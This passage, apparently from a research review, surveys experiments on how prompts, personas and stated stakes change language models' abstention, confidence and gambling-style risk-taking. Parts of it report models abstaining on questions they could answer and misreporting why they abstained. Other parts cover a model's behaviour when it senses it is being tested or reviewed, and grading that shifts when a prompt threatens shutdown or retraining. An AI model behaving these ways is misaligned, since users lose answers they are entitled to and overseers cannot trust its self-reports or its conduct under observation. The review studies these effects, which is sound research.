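In the last experiment, the researchers set a threshold between 0% and 100%. The model had to answer if its confidence was above the threshold and otherwise choose the fifth option, which now meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" model for advice. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it literally. According to the researchers' fitted equation, GPT-4o had an even chance of abstaining when the threshold was about 46% and its confidence was 80%, or when the threshold was about 10% and its confidence was 60%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the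 time, so a threshold of 10% should almost never lead to abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

DeepSeek followed the instruction much more closely. At 80% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 76%. The equation uses rescaled token probabilities as its measure of confidence, so GPT-4o's apparent caution could be partly due to a difference between those probabilities and whatever the model used to decide.

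How often Gemma 3 27B abstained depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one that led it to abstain on every question.

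Gemma's main threshold results therefore come from a prompt that the researchers chose because it worked. They show that the model can follow a threshold, but not that it usually does. Any effect of a self-description on abstention is also harder to interpret, because rewording the prompt can by itself greatly change how often the model abstains.

### Why the results differ

The two studies partly answer different questions, because a model can abstain when its confidence is low and yet not adjust its cut-off when the penalty for an error changes. It remains unexplained why stated thresholds changed abstention but stated penalties did not.

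With a penalty of λ = 10, a model must derive that it needs about 91% confidence to answer, estimate its own confidence and compare the two. Stating the threshold removes the first step. Some evidence suggests these steps matter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a 2025 experiment in which leading models refused more as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about the expected score. The near-total lack of response to penalties in RiskEval is therefore not universal.

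Wording probably also contributed. According to the same paper, Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain affected abstention more than the size of the penalty did, and Zong and colleagues found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. The DeepMind researchers made abstaining attractive, first by writing "It's better to be safe than sorry" and later by offering advice from an oracle, whereas abstaining in RiskEval earned nothing. But wording probably doesn't explain everything, since Wang and colleagues' explicit instruction to abstain when unsure had almost no effect.

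The choice of models explains less of the difference, since both studies tested DeepSeek models from the V3 family and versions of Qwen3-Next. DeepSeek abstained on 82% of questions after the DeepMind warning, while DeepSeek-V3.2 answered nearly every question in RiskEval.

Training models to reason could reduce abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining when they should. The DeepMind study used only models that answered without reasoning. But RiskEval's ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, also answered almost everything, so reasoning cannot account for the conflict.

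The DeepMind researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and they reworded the prompt for Gemma. Wang and colleagues kept every model and did not adapt their prompts. Excluding models and adapting prompts is better for learning what models can do, while Wang and colleagues' approach is better for learning what they do by default. The results suggest that many models can use their confidence to abstain when a prompt makes abstaining explicit and attractive, but that we cannot rely on them to abstain whenever a penalty makes it the better choice.

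### Offering an "Unknown" option

Models can also abstain more often for reasons that have little to do with doubt. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, though it was never the right answer.

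The models chose the new option 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 nano had the largest drop, from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two question sets. Adding the option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had almost the same effect. One model's response described choosing "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the behaviour and that models may have learned to imitate the form of abstention.

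When the researchers re-asked the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the extra option, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing alone would give 50%. If the models answered some questions reliably and guessed on the rest, the reliable share was only about a third (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66). Answering was still the better choice because errors carried no penalty. If the penalty for a mistake were more than about 1.9 points, a model that was right 66% of the time would do better to abstain. The models therefore abstained too often for this test, but many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty.

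Other evidence from the same study suggests that some did not. In 40.6% of the cases where a model abstained, a separate classifier found that its written reasoning had reached the right conclusion. The models also explained their abstentions poorly. When asked whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question was unanswerable, they chose the second explanation at least 94.6% of the time.

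An instruction in the system prompt can make models abstain more often when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model should not answer, such as when a question has a false premise or lacks necessary information. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more on unanswerable questions, and the share of their abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly. The prompt told the models how to behave but did not describe their ability or status, so this result does not show that self-descriptions affect abstention.

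### Praise, oversight and earlier confidence

The closest experiment to flattery in this area is in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025). It gave a single open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, arithmetic and calendar problems with wording that promised praise either for caution when the model was unsure or for confident, concise answers. Each combination of wording and reasoning effort had 24 runs.

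| | Praise for caution | Praise for competence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, medium reasoning | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy, high reasoning | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Answers with hedging | 12.5–16.7% | 4.2% |
| Wrong but confident answers | 4 | 8 |

With high reasoning effort, the accuracy gap is three answers out of 24, which chance could easily produce. The counts of confident errors are also small. Even if they held up in a larger sample, they would reflect a promise of praise, which worked more like an instruction than a description. A model told that confidence will earn praise has a reason to sound confident, whatever it believes about its ability. "You are a brilliant mathematician" doesn't directly give it that reason. Ahmed and colleagues also measured hedging, which differs from abstaining because the model still gives an answer.

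They tested signs of being watched in the same way. In one version, they told the model that someone would review its reasoning and asked it to show its steps. In the other, they asked only for a brief final answer. At both medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B gave two confident wrong answers in the first version and four in the second. Accuracy in the first version was slightly lower at medium effort and slightly higher at high effort. In another comparison, with 50 runs per condition, exam-like wording made the reasoning several hundred characters longer but had little effect on refusals, which stayed near zero.

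These comparisons are relevant to stakes if a model treats a test as more important than an ordinary request. However, the researchers also changed the requested format, and a model that shows its steps has more opportunity to express doubt. The results are too small and mixed to show that GPT-OSS-20B takes fewer risks when it detects a test.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that look up evidence before answering. It found a larger effect from inserting an earlier turn in which the assistant confidently made a claim. When the evidence was neutral, this turn cut abstention by 31.9 percentage points in a Gemma model and 6.7 points in gpt-oss, compared with no hint. With partial evidence, it cut Gemma's abstention by 14.3 points. A Nemotron model hardly ever abstained with any hint.

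This suggests that a model may abstain less when the conversation already presents it as confident. But the earlier turn contained a claim as well as a confident tone, and Gemma may have adopted the claim. When a user insisted on a claim, some models abstained more, and gpt-oss's abstention rose by 41.3 points. The researchers note that this user asked for confirmation, and that a model unable to confirm the claim might reply that it could not answer, which they counted as abstention.

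### How much current models differ

Current models differ greatly in how often they abstain, even without a description that flatters them or removes the stakes. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question had four answers and an option to abstain. The researchers also made a second version of each question, in which they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Each model answered both versions three times.

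| Model | Abstention with the right answer present | Abstention with the right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Abstention varied much more from model to model. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so errors in the answer key may have hidden some of the models' sensitivity to the removal.

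Abstaining can be reasonable even when the right answer is among the options, because the model may not know which one it is. The published rates imply that, on questions that had a right answer, Astra answered about 34% correctly and 3% incorrectly, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered about 58% correctly and 42% incorrectly. Sol therefore scores higher if wrong answers lose no points (about 0.58 points per question against 0.34), but Astra scores higher if each wrong answer loses one point (about 0.31 against 0.15).

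A self-description that made models more willing to answer could not reduce Terra's abstention rate, which is already zero, but it could reduce Astra's by up to 63 points. A study that tested only Terra might conclude that the description had no effect.

Guessing rates also vary widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates what it calls a hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. This is the share of questions on which a model guesses instead of declining, out of those it fails to answer correctly. In its November 2026 post "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", the firm reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October 2026 post "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." lists 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

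A low rate does not require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on one version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The ranking can also change between tests. On the Arctic questions, Gemini models rarely abstained and Astra abstained most. On AA-Omniscience, the Gemini models guessed least and GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than the other three. The model versions differ, and the Arctic benchmark lists abstention among the answer options, so it is unclear how much of this reversal comes from the models and how much from the format.

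### Saying that nothing is at stake

No known experiment compares how often a model abstains with and without a sentence such as "nothing depends on this" while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, though several are similar.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions that they could answer with "I don't know". One version had no scoring rule, and another gave 1 point for a right answer and took away 100 for a wrong one. But the scored version also told models to maximise the expected reward. The version without a scoring rule didn't say that mistakes had no penalty, so models may still have assumed that mistakes mattered.

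*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) compared a plain prompt with one that listed points for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Only the second prompt offered the option to refuse, so that option alone could explain a difference in results. In one of the scored settings, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. If refusing scores 0, even a random guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average, so a model should always answer. The penalty in this setting is small, but the stakes are not, because a right answer earns so much.

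*Context Over Content* (2026) has the cleanest change of wording, although it measured how leniently models grade answers, not how often they abstain. The researchers added one sentence about consequences to the system prompt and kept everything else fixed. In two versions, low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown. In a third, high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The researchers expected the third version to make grading stricter, but it made grading more lenient. The meaning of a sentence about stakes can therefore be a poor guide to the direction of its effect. The same design could measure abstention, preferably with an irrelevant sentence as a further comparison.

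RiskEval is currently the best basis for predicting how models would behave with no penalty for errors. The models it tested abstained about as rarely when a wrong answer lost 0.1 points, the smallest penalty, as when it lost 100. Removing the penalty entirely would probably change little, because these models already answer as if there were none.

That prediction is weaker for the Claude models and Astra, which abstained often on the Arctic questions, so they have more room to change. A description that removes the stakes might lead them to guess more because they respond to the payoffs, because it implies that guesses are welcome, or because any new sentence changes their behaviour, as rewording did for Gemma. More guessing would be harmful if a developer used the same description in an application where people rely on the answers.

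## Experiments on bets, gambles and risky choices

When a model can only answer or abstain, a small increase in its willingness to take risks may not change its choice. Bets and gambles can detect smaller changes because the model chooses how much risk to take. But the results are harder to interpret, because the prompts often combine descriptions such as "You are a wealthy investor" with instructions such as "avoid unnecessary risk".

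### Choosing between gambles

In the simplest experiments, the model makes one choice at a time and knows the odds. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asked GPT-4o for the smallest amount of money it would accept instead of a gamble. If the gamble is an even chance of $100 or nothing, someone who cares only about the average payoff would accept no less than $50. Someone averse to risk would accept less, and someone who likes risk would demand more.

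The researchers fitted these amounts to cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which a gain of x dollars has a subjective value of x^α. An α of 1 means indifference to risk, and a lower α means risk aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study of people found a median α of 0.88. At that value, the even chance of $100 is worth about $45.50, ignoring the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.

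Without a persona, GPT-4o's amounts almost exactly matched the average payoffs. The researchers then gave it personalities by putting strings of adjectives in the system prompt, such as "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy" for low conscientiousness. They varied the strength of each Big Five trait separately. α correlated positively with openness (0.63) and extraversion (0.28). The other three traits had no significant relation with α.

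The prompts describe a character without mentioning gambling, so GPT-4o was not simply following an instruction to take risks. However, no personality made GPT-4o prefer risk when it stood to gain money, and in the older GPT-4-Turbo higher openness lowered α. As with calibration, the stereotype of a personality did not reliably predict its effect. Agreeable people tend to take fewer risks, but agreeable personas made GPT-4o give less extra weight to losses (a correlation of −0.68 with loss aversion).

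Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested shorter descriptions on 12 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation or older. They used classic questions from psychology, including this pair:

- You have received $1,000. Do you want another $500 for certain, or an even chance of another $1,000?
- You have received $2,000. Do you want to lose $500 for certain, or take an even chance of losing $1,000?

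Both questions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain amount in the first question and gamble in the second, which is inconsistent if only the final amount matters.

In one sentence added to the start of the prompt, Bini and colleagues asked the model to think of itself either as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, or as "a real-world retail investor". For questions about preferences, the table shows the percentage-point change from the prompt without a role.

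| | Rational investor | Retail investor |
|---|---|---|
| Rational answers | +4.3 | −3.9 |
| Choices made with confidence above 0.9 | +6.6 | −6.0 |
| Choices the model attributed to analytical thinking | +11.4 | −8.0 |

The experiment did not include an irrelevant sentence for comparison, but the two roles can serve as controls for each other because both add a sentence about being an investor. The share of highly confident choices differed between them by 12.6 points. Part of that difference comes from an instruction, because the rational-investor sentence also specifies a method of deciding. The retail-investor sentence specifies neither a method nor a goal, so its effect of 4 to 8 points is better evidence of what a description alone does.

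These figures are of little use for judging calibration, because a choice between gambles has no right answer in the way that a trivia question does, so confidence can't be compared with accuracy. When Bini and colleagues controlled statistically for confidence and style of thinking, the effect of the role on the answers shrank. The rational-investor role may therefore have helped partly by prompting more calculation, although the models' own reports of their reasoning are weak evidence of how they reasoned.

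### Personas that name an attitude to risk

Personas have much larger effects when they include the character's attitude to risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chose either safe development, which moved it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5 and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

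The company in front won a prize of 100 but could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had made six unsafe choices in nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The prompt assigned each company's executive one of six personas, from very cautious to very bold, adapted from a scale economists use to measure attitudes to risk. The table shows how much the share of unsafe choices rose from the most cautious persona to the boldest.

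| Model | Rise in unsafe choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |

In an earlier study with the same game, 341 people first took a paid test of their attitude to risk. Their results were almost uncorrelated with how often they chose unsafe development (r = −0.015). The average share of unsafe choices was between 49% and 62% at every level of the test.

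However, the models read their persona before every decision, while the human players had no instruction to act on their attitude to risk. People told to play a reckless executive might have changed their behaviour too. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the persona as a strong instruction, not as evidence that the models have stable risk preferences.

The difference between the two extreme personas also overstates what a bold persona adds to a prompt without one. In races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues report results for two models with and without personas. Pooling their figures for companies that were leading, trailing or in between gives these shares of unsafe choices:

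| Persona | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 84% |
| Cautious (levels 1–2) | 7% | 3% |
| Middle (levels 3–4) | 38% | 95% |
| Bold (levels 5–6) | 58% | 99% |

Bold personas raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of choosing unsafe development by only 15 points, because the model already chose it most of the time. Cautious personas lowered the rate by 81 points. For GPT-5-nano, bold personas had a larger effect than cautious ones.

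It is also unclear how well the models understood the gamble. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules of the game correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. Larger models may do much better. A persona can change a model's choices whether or not the model can work out which choice has the higher expected payoff.

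In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) varied only the persona in the prompt and published each persona's exact wording. Llama 3.3 70B played a foraging game along a line of nine locations, worth from 1 point at location 1 and 4 at location 2 up to 81 at location 9. A predator was more likely to attack at farther locations, and if it did, the model lost 10 points and earned nothing that round. The model had to learn the danger from experience over 120 rounds. The table covers the last 60 rounds and includes a group of 764 people for comparison.

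| Player | Average location | Rounds with an attack | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Averse" persona | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.70 |
| No persona | 4.26 | 23.8% | 11.62 |
| "Neutral" persona | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.09 |
| "Risky" persona | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.68 |
| People | 4.94 | 32.7% | 11.40 |

The risky persona earned the most, even though the predator attacked it in more than half of the rounds. At location 7, success earns 49 points, so the average is about 0.42 × 49 − 0.58 × 10 = 14.8 points. Taking more risk was therefore not a mistake in this game, and counting only attacks would have made the most successful persona look reckless.

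The researchers named each persona after the behaviour it produced, which did not always match its text. The "averse" persona read "You believe the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff" and added that the model intended to weigh gains and losses evenly. Following this literally should have led to the best average score, but the model earned about half as much as it did with the risky persona. One possible reason is that talk of weighing losses suggests caution, even when the text recommends weighing them evenly with gains.

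The risky persona included both an attitude and an intention to "lean toward the bolder option" when a choice involved risk, which is close to an instruction. In a pilot with ten runs per level, Okada and colleagues compared such personas with plain labels, such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and with descriptions of Big Five traits. They summarised each persona's behaviour with a number, θ, which is 1 for a risk-neutral player and lower for a more cautious one.

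| Type of persona | Range of θ, from most cautious to boldest |
|---|---|
| Attitude and intention | 0.00 to 1.34 |
| Plain label | 0.00 to 1.35 |
| Big Five traits | 0.07 to 0.92 |

The plain labels worked as well as the statements of intention, so a description can change behaviour as much as an instruction does. Its effect seems to depend on whether it names the behaviour in question. The Big Five descriptions, which don't mention risk, had a smaller effect and never made the model risk-seeking on average. This fits the results for GPT-4o's choices between gambles.

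None of these personas gave the model evidence about the odds or changed the points it could win, so the changes in behaviour fit role-play or obedience better than rational updating. Flattering descriptions such as "You are a world-class expert" do not mention an attitude to risk, so their effect on betting may be closer to that of the personality prompts than to the swings of 50 to 98 points in the race game.

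### Rich and poor gamblers

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, seemed to find that GPT-4.1 bet less when it was described as rich, even though wealth can justify larger bets. The model played simulated slot machines as a rich, a middle-income or a poor person. In each of up to 50 rounds, it chose a bet or stopped.

A winning bet paid back twice the stake. Bets won 50% of the time on one machine and 35% on another. On the third, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model was not told which machine it was playing. It played 50 sessions on each machine under each persona, making 6,950 decisions in total.

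| | Rich | Middle-income | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | $10,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Average rounds, including the decision to stop | 1.1 | 7.8 | 37.4 |
| Average bet | $9.64 | $22.48 | $6.74 |
| Average bet as a share of starting balance | 0.1% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| Average risk score the model reported (0–100) | 17.5 | 40.2 | 63.4 |

The poor persona made the smallest bets in dollars but the largest as a share of its balance. The rich persona hardly played. It made 166 decisions in 150 sessions, and 150 of them were to stop. Its average bet of $9.64 counts each stop as a bet of $0. The 16 real bets averaged about $100, or 1% of the balance.

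Dubedy interprets this pattern through prospect theory, which holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they feel they are losing. On this reading, a poor person, unlike a rich one, starts in a state of loss. Dubedy also considers a simpler explanation, that the model was completing a stereotype of how rich and poor people behave.

But the prompts also gave each persona a goal. The rich persona's goal was to "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk", the middle-income persona's was to seek steady growth while managing risk, and the poor persona's was to "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation". In a game where the only safe action is to stop, an instruction to avoid unnecessary risk is close to an instruction to stop at once. The rich persona's behavior may therefore have been due entirely to its goal and not to its wealth.

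Dubedy replies that the prompts did not tell the poor persona to play 34 times as many rounds as the rich one, or to call its own strategy risk-seeking 85% of the time. The prompts did not specify the size of the effect, but its direction was still predictable from the goals. The starting balances also differed by a factor of 200, which Dubedy acknowledges as a limitation.

Status, balance and goal all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Swapping the rich and poor personas' goals would have separated the effect of the goal from the rest, and giving both personas the same balance would have separated the effect of the word "rich" from that of the money.

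The persona, with its goal and balance, seemed to affect the model more than what happened in the game. When the model took the persona of a poor person, the risk score it reported had almost no relation to the round number (a rank correlation of 0.03). The model rated the machine that won 50% of the time as only slightly fairer than the one that won 35% (60.0 against 54.3 out of 100).

The model's confidence scores were also higher when it stopped (65.4 out of 100) than when it played (56.6). The scores probably reflected confidence in the decision, not the chance of winning. A researcher who took them as confidence about the next bet could mistake a very cautious persona for an overconfident one.

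### Goals and free bet sizes

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) varied goals separately from other parts of the prompt. Four models started with $100 and played a slot machine that won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake. The prompt stated these odds. Each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, so the Kelly stake was zero and quitting was the best way to keep the money.

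Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average rounds with free bets | Average loss with free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $27.00 |
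| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $51.77 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that giving models more freedom makes them take more risk, but part of the difference in bankruptcies between free and fixed bets follows from the limit on bet size. A player with $100 who can bet only $10 at a time cannot go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds, and under that rule the models stopped after 1.8 to 5.8 rounds on average. A player who can bet any amount can bet all $100 at once, with a 70% chance of bankruptcy. A fairer test would compare free bets with fixed bets of the same average size.

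Bankruptcy is also an incomplete measure of harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku went bankrupt less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash but lost almost twice as much money, because it made smaller bets for much longer. Its bets averaged about $18, compared with about $45 for Gemini.

The researchers then added up to five sentences to the prompt, in all 32 combinations. Two stated goals: "Your explicit goal is to double your initial funds to $200" and "Your primary directive is to maximize your rewards". Both raised bankruptcy rates, the number of rounds and the size of bets when the models could choose their stakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku reacted more strongly than the two GPT models.

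The sentence about doubling the money makes risk-taking reasonable, because a player who quits with $100 has no chance of reaching $200, while a single $50 bet reaches it 30% of the time. Some bankruptcies under this prompt therefore result from pursuing the goal the researchers set. The sentence about maximising rewards doesn't justify betting, since every bet reduces the expected amount of money. It may have encouraged betting by suggesting that the researchers wanted the model to play.

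A third sentence repeated the information in the main prompt that a win pays three times the bet, which raised the bankruptcy rate by 8.7 percentage points. Another sentence, which repeated the 30% chance of winning and added that the model would lose about 70% of the time, slightly reduced bankruptcies. Drawing attention to a fact already in the prompt can therefore change how much risk a model takes, even without giving it a new goal.

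Lee and colleagues also report that bankruptcies rose almost linearly with the number of added sentences (r = 0.991), and suggest that complex prompts cause irrational gambling. But if each sentence has its own effect and most of the effects are increases, the average over all combinations would also rise linearly, so the result doesn't show that complexity itself matters.

The models increased their bets more often after wins than after losses, just as people gamble more freely with recent winnings. The rate was 14.5% after one win and 22.0% after five in a row, compared with 7% to 10% after losses.

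All 32 prompts described the model as "an autonomous agent" whose goal was to make rational and strategic decisions. Because this self-description never changed, the experiment cannot show its effect, but it is good evidence that goals and emphasis affect gambling.

### Reading confidence from stakes

When models bet on factual predictions, the size of the bet can reflect their confidence as well as their willingness to take risks, whereas the odds on a slot machine don't depend on what a model knows. In Todasco's pilot with a fictional currency, accuracy rose with each increase in bet size.

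| Stake (coins) | Number of bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

However, the bets were on the answers of six other models, and the bettors read a short description of each one's abilities. Those models' accuracy ranged from 22% for the small Gemma 2 2B to 97% for DeepSeek R1, so bettors may have staked more simply because a strong model was facing an easy question. Predicting whether another model will be right is useful, but it is a different skill from knowing when one's own answer is wrong, which a flattering self-description might impair.

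The bettors started with 1 million coins and finished with 6.7 million on average. This profit is weak evidence that they sized their bets well. A model that matched the average accuracy in each of the four rounds and split its whole bankroll equally among that round's 150 predictions would have finished with about 7.0 million.

Accuracy improved by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds when the models placed bets, and by 2.9 points when they did not (p = .011). The betting runs started about four points lower, so some of the extra improvement closed that gap, but they also ended about five points higher. Todasco suggests that a falling balance may make errors more noticeable than a list of wrong predictions does, though the instruction to maximise the balance may also have contributed to the improvement.

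Even with the same prompt, models vary in how much they bet on real events. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, gave four models identical instructions and had them predict all 104 matches. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money at bookmakers' odds.

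The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their accuracy ranged only from 65.4% to 68.3%, but they bet very differently.

| Model | Bets | Average stake | Return on money staked | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | −0.20 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | 0.54 |
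| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | 0.85 |

Gemini staked four times as much per bet as Claude, although the two almost always predicted the same result. If a researcher had given Gemini an expert persona and Claude a plain prompt, the difference in stakes would have looked like a large effect of the persona. Experiments on personas therefore need to compare each model with itself, with and without the persona.

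Staking more when less confident, as Claude tended to do, can be sensible. When bets have different odds, a good bettor looks for outcomes that are likelier than the odds imply. If an underdog has a 25% chance of winning and pays back five times the stake, betting on it makes an average profit of 25%. Betting on a favourite that has a 70% chance and pays back 1.4 times the stake loses 2% on average. Claude tried to find such underdogs, placing 58% of its bets on results other than the bookmakers' favourite, but it lost 24% of the money it staked on those bets.

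The differences in profit are less reliable than the differences in staking, because returns from a single tournament, with no more than 104 bets per model, may depend heavily on luck. Favourites won slightly more often than their odds implied, which helped models that backed them. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned about 10%, roughly Grok's return, without any judgement about how much to stake.

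Ding and colleagues found that all four models, including Gemini, which bet most heavily, were underconfident about the result they rated most likely. That result happened more often than their probabilities implied. Gemini's confidence in its top pick also had the lowest calibration error (an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.097 to 0.116 for the others). A self-description could therefore make a model bet more without making its stated confidence less calibrated, and a study would need to measure both to detect this.

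### When other framings matter more than personas

Personas that named an attitude to risk had very large effects, but personas in general do not. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve paper, compared personas with other ways of changing economic choices. Its main task was the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. The game involves generosity, not risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about betting.

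A player who divides a sum of money and cares only about their own share would give nothing away. Most models gave close to half, but for several of them the amount depended on how the prompt placed them in the game. In one version, the model advised the player who divided the money. In the others, the model was that player, and the prompt described the game in either the third person or the first. The table shows the estimated share given away.

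| Model | Adviser | Player, third person | Player, first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

Telling Llama 4 Scout that it was the player rather than the adviser moved its answer from almost none of the sum to almost half. The size of the sum made little difference. Cook and colleagues also found that models became more self-interested when the prompt disguised the game as a currency exchange.

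Personas had a weaker effect and were less reliable in newer models. Cook and colleagues chose 60 fictional people from a public collection, each with an age, an occupation, a home town and a few sentences of biography. They estimated from the text how willing each person would be to take risks. One was a 54-year-old secretary with an "occasional competitive streak". A model given such a biography has to infer what that person would do with the money. It doesn't have to make that inference when it plays a bold executive in the race game, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

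Telling the model its place in the game is also a kind of self-description, because it describes the model's situation. The comparison therefore suggests that a short statement about the model's part in the decision can matter more than a detailed biography, not that self-descriptions are weak. In a betting study, the equivalent would be telling the model whether it is risking its own balance or advising someone else.

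Bini and colleagues found that longer text about the decision could outweigh the effect of a role. The rational-investor sentence did not make answers to three questions about risk more rational when they combined it with a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility. When they added a summary of the mistakes that prospect theory describes, with an instruction to avoid them, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and answers that resembled the typical human mistake rose by about 20. Describing the mistakes may have made the models more likely to make them.

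The role sentence alone changed rational answers by only about four points. System prompts in deployed applications often surround a self-description with much longer instructions and background information, so the effect of a self-description in a short experimental prompt may not carry over to them.

### Compliments and imaginary money

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a compliment, or of whether the money is real, on the size of the bets. Comparing the studies can't isolate these effects either, because their games, models and goals all differ.

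All the bets used imaginary money. Ding and colleagues told all four models that their bets were virtual, and Todasco's currency was openly fictional. It is therefore unknown whether the same models would have bet less if the prompt had said that a real person would bear the losses. People become more cautious when large sums are real, but that finding comes from people who could lose the money, so it may not apply to models.

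Cook and colleagues' finding that the size of the sum hardly mattered does not show that models ignore stakes. Dividing a larger sum involves no greater risk, and the models may reasonably have treated fairness as a matter of proportions. Changing the number of imaginary dollars also does not test whether real money would matter.

The closest evidence on flattery comes from Okada and colleagues' risky persona, which described the model as feeling "able to handle it", as well as considering risk worthwhile and intending to be bold. The phrase "able to handle it" attributes ability to the model, as "You are an expert" does, but Okada and colleagues never used it without the rest of the persona. Using it alone would have come close to testing whether a belief in its own ability is enough to make a model take more risk.

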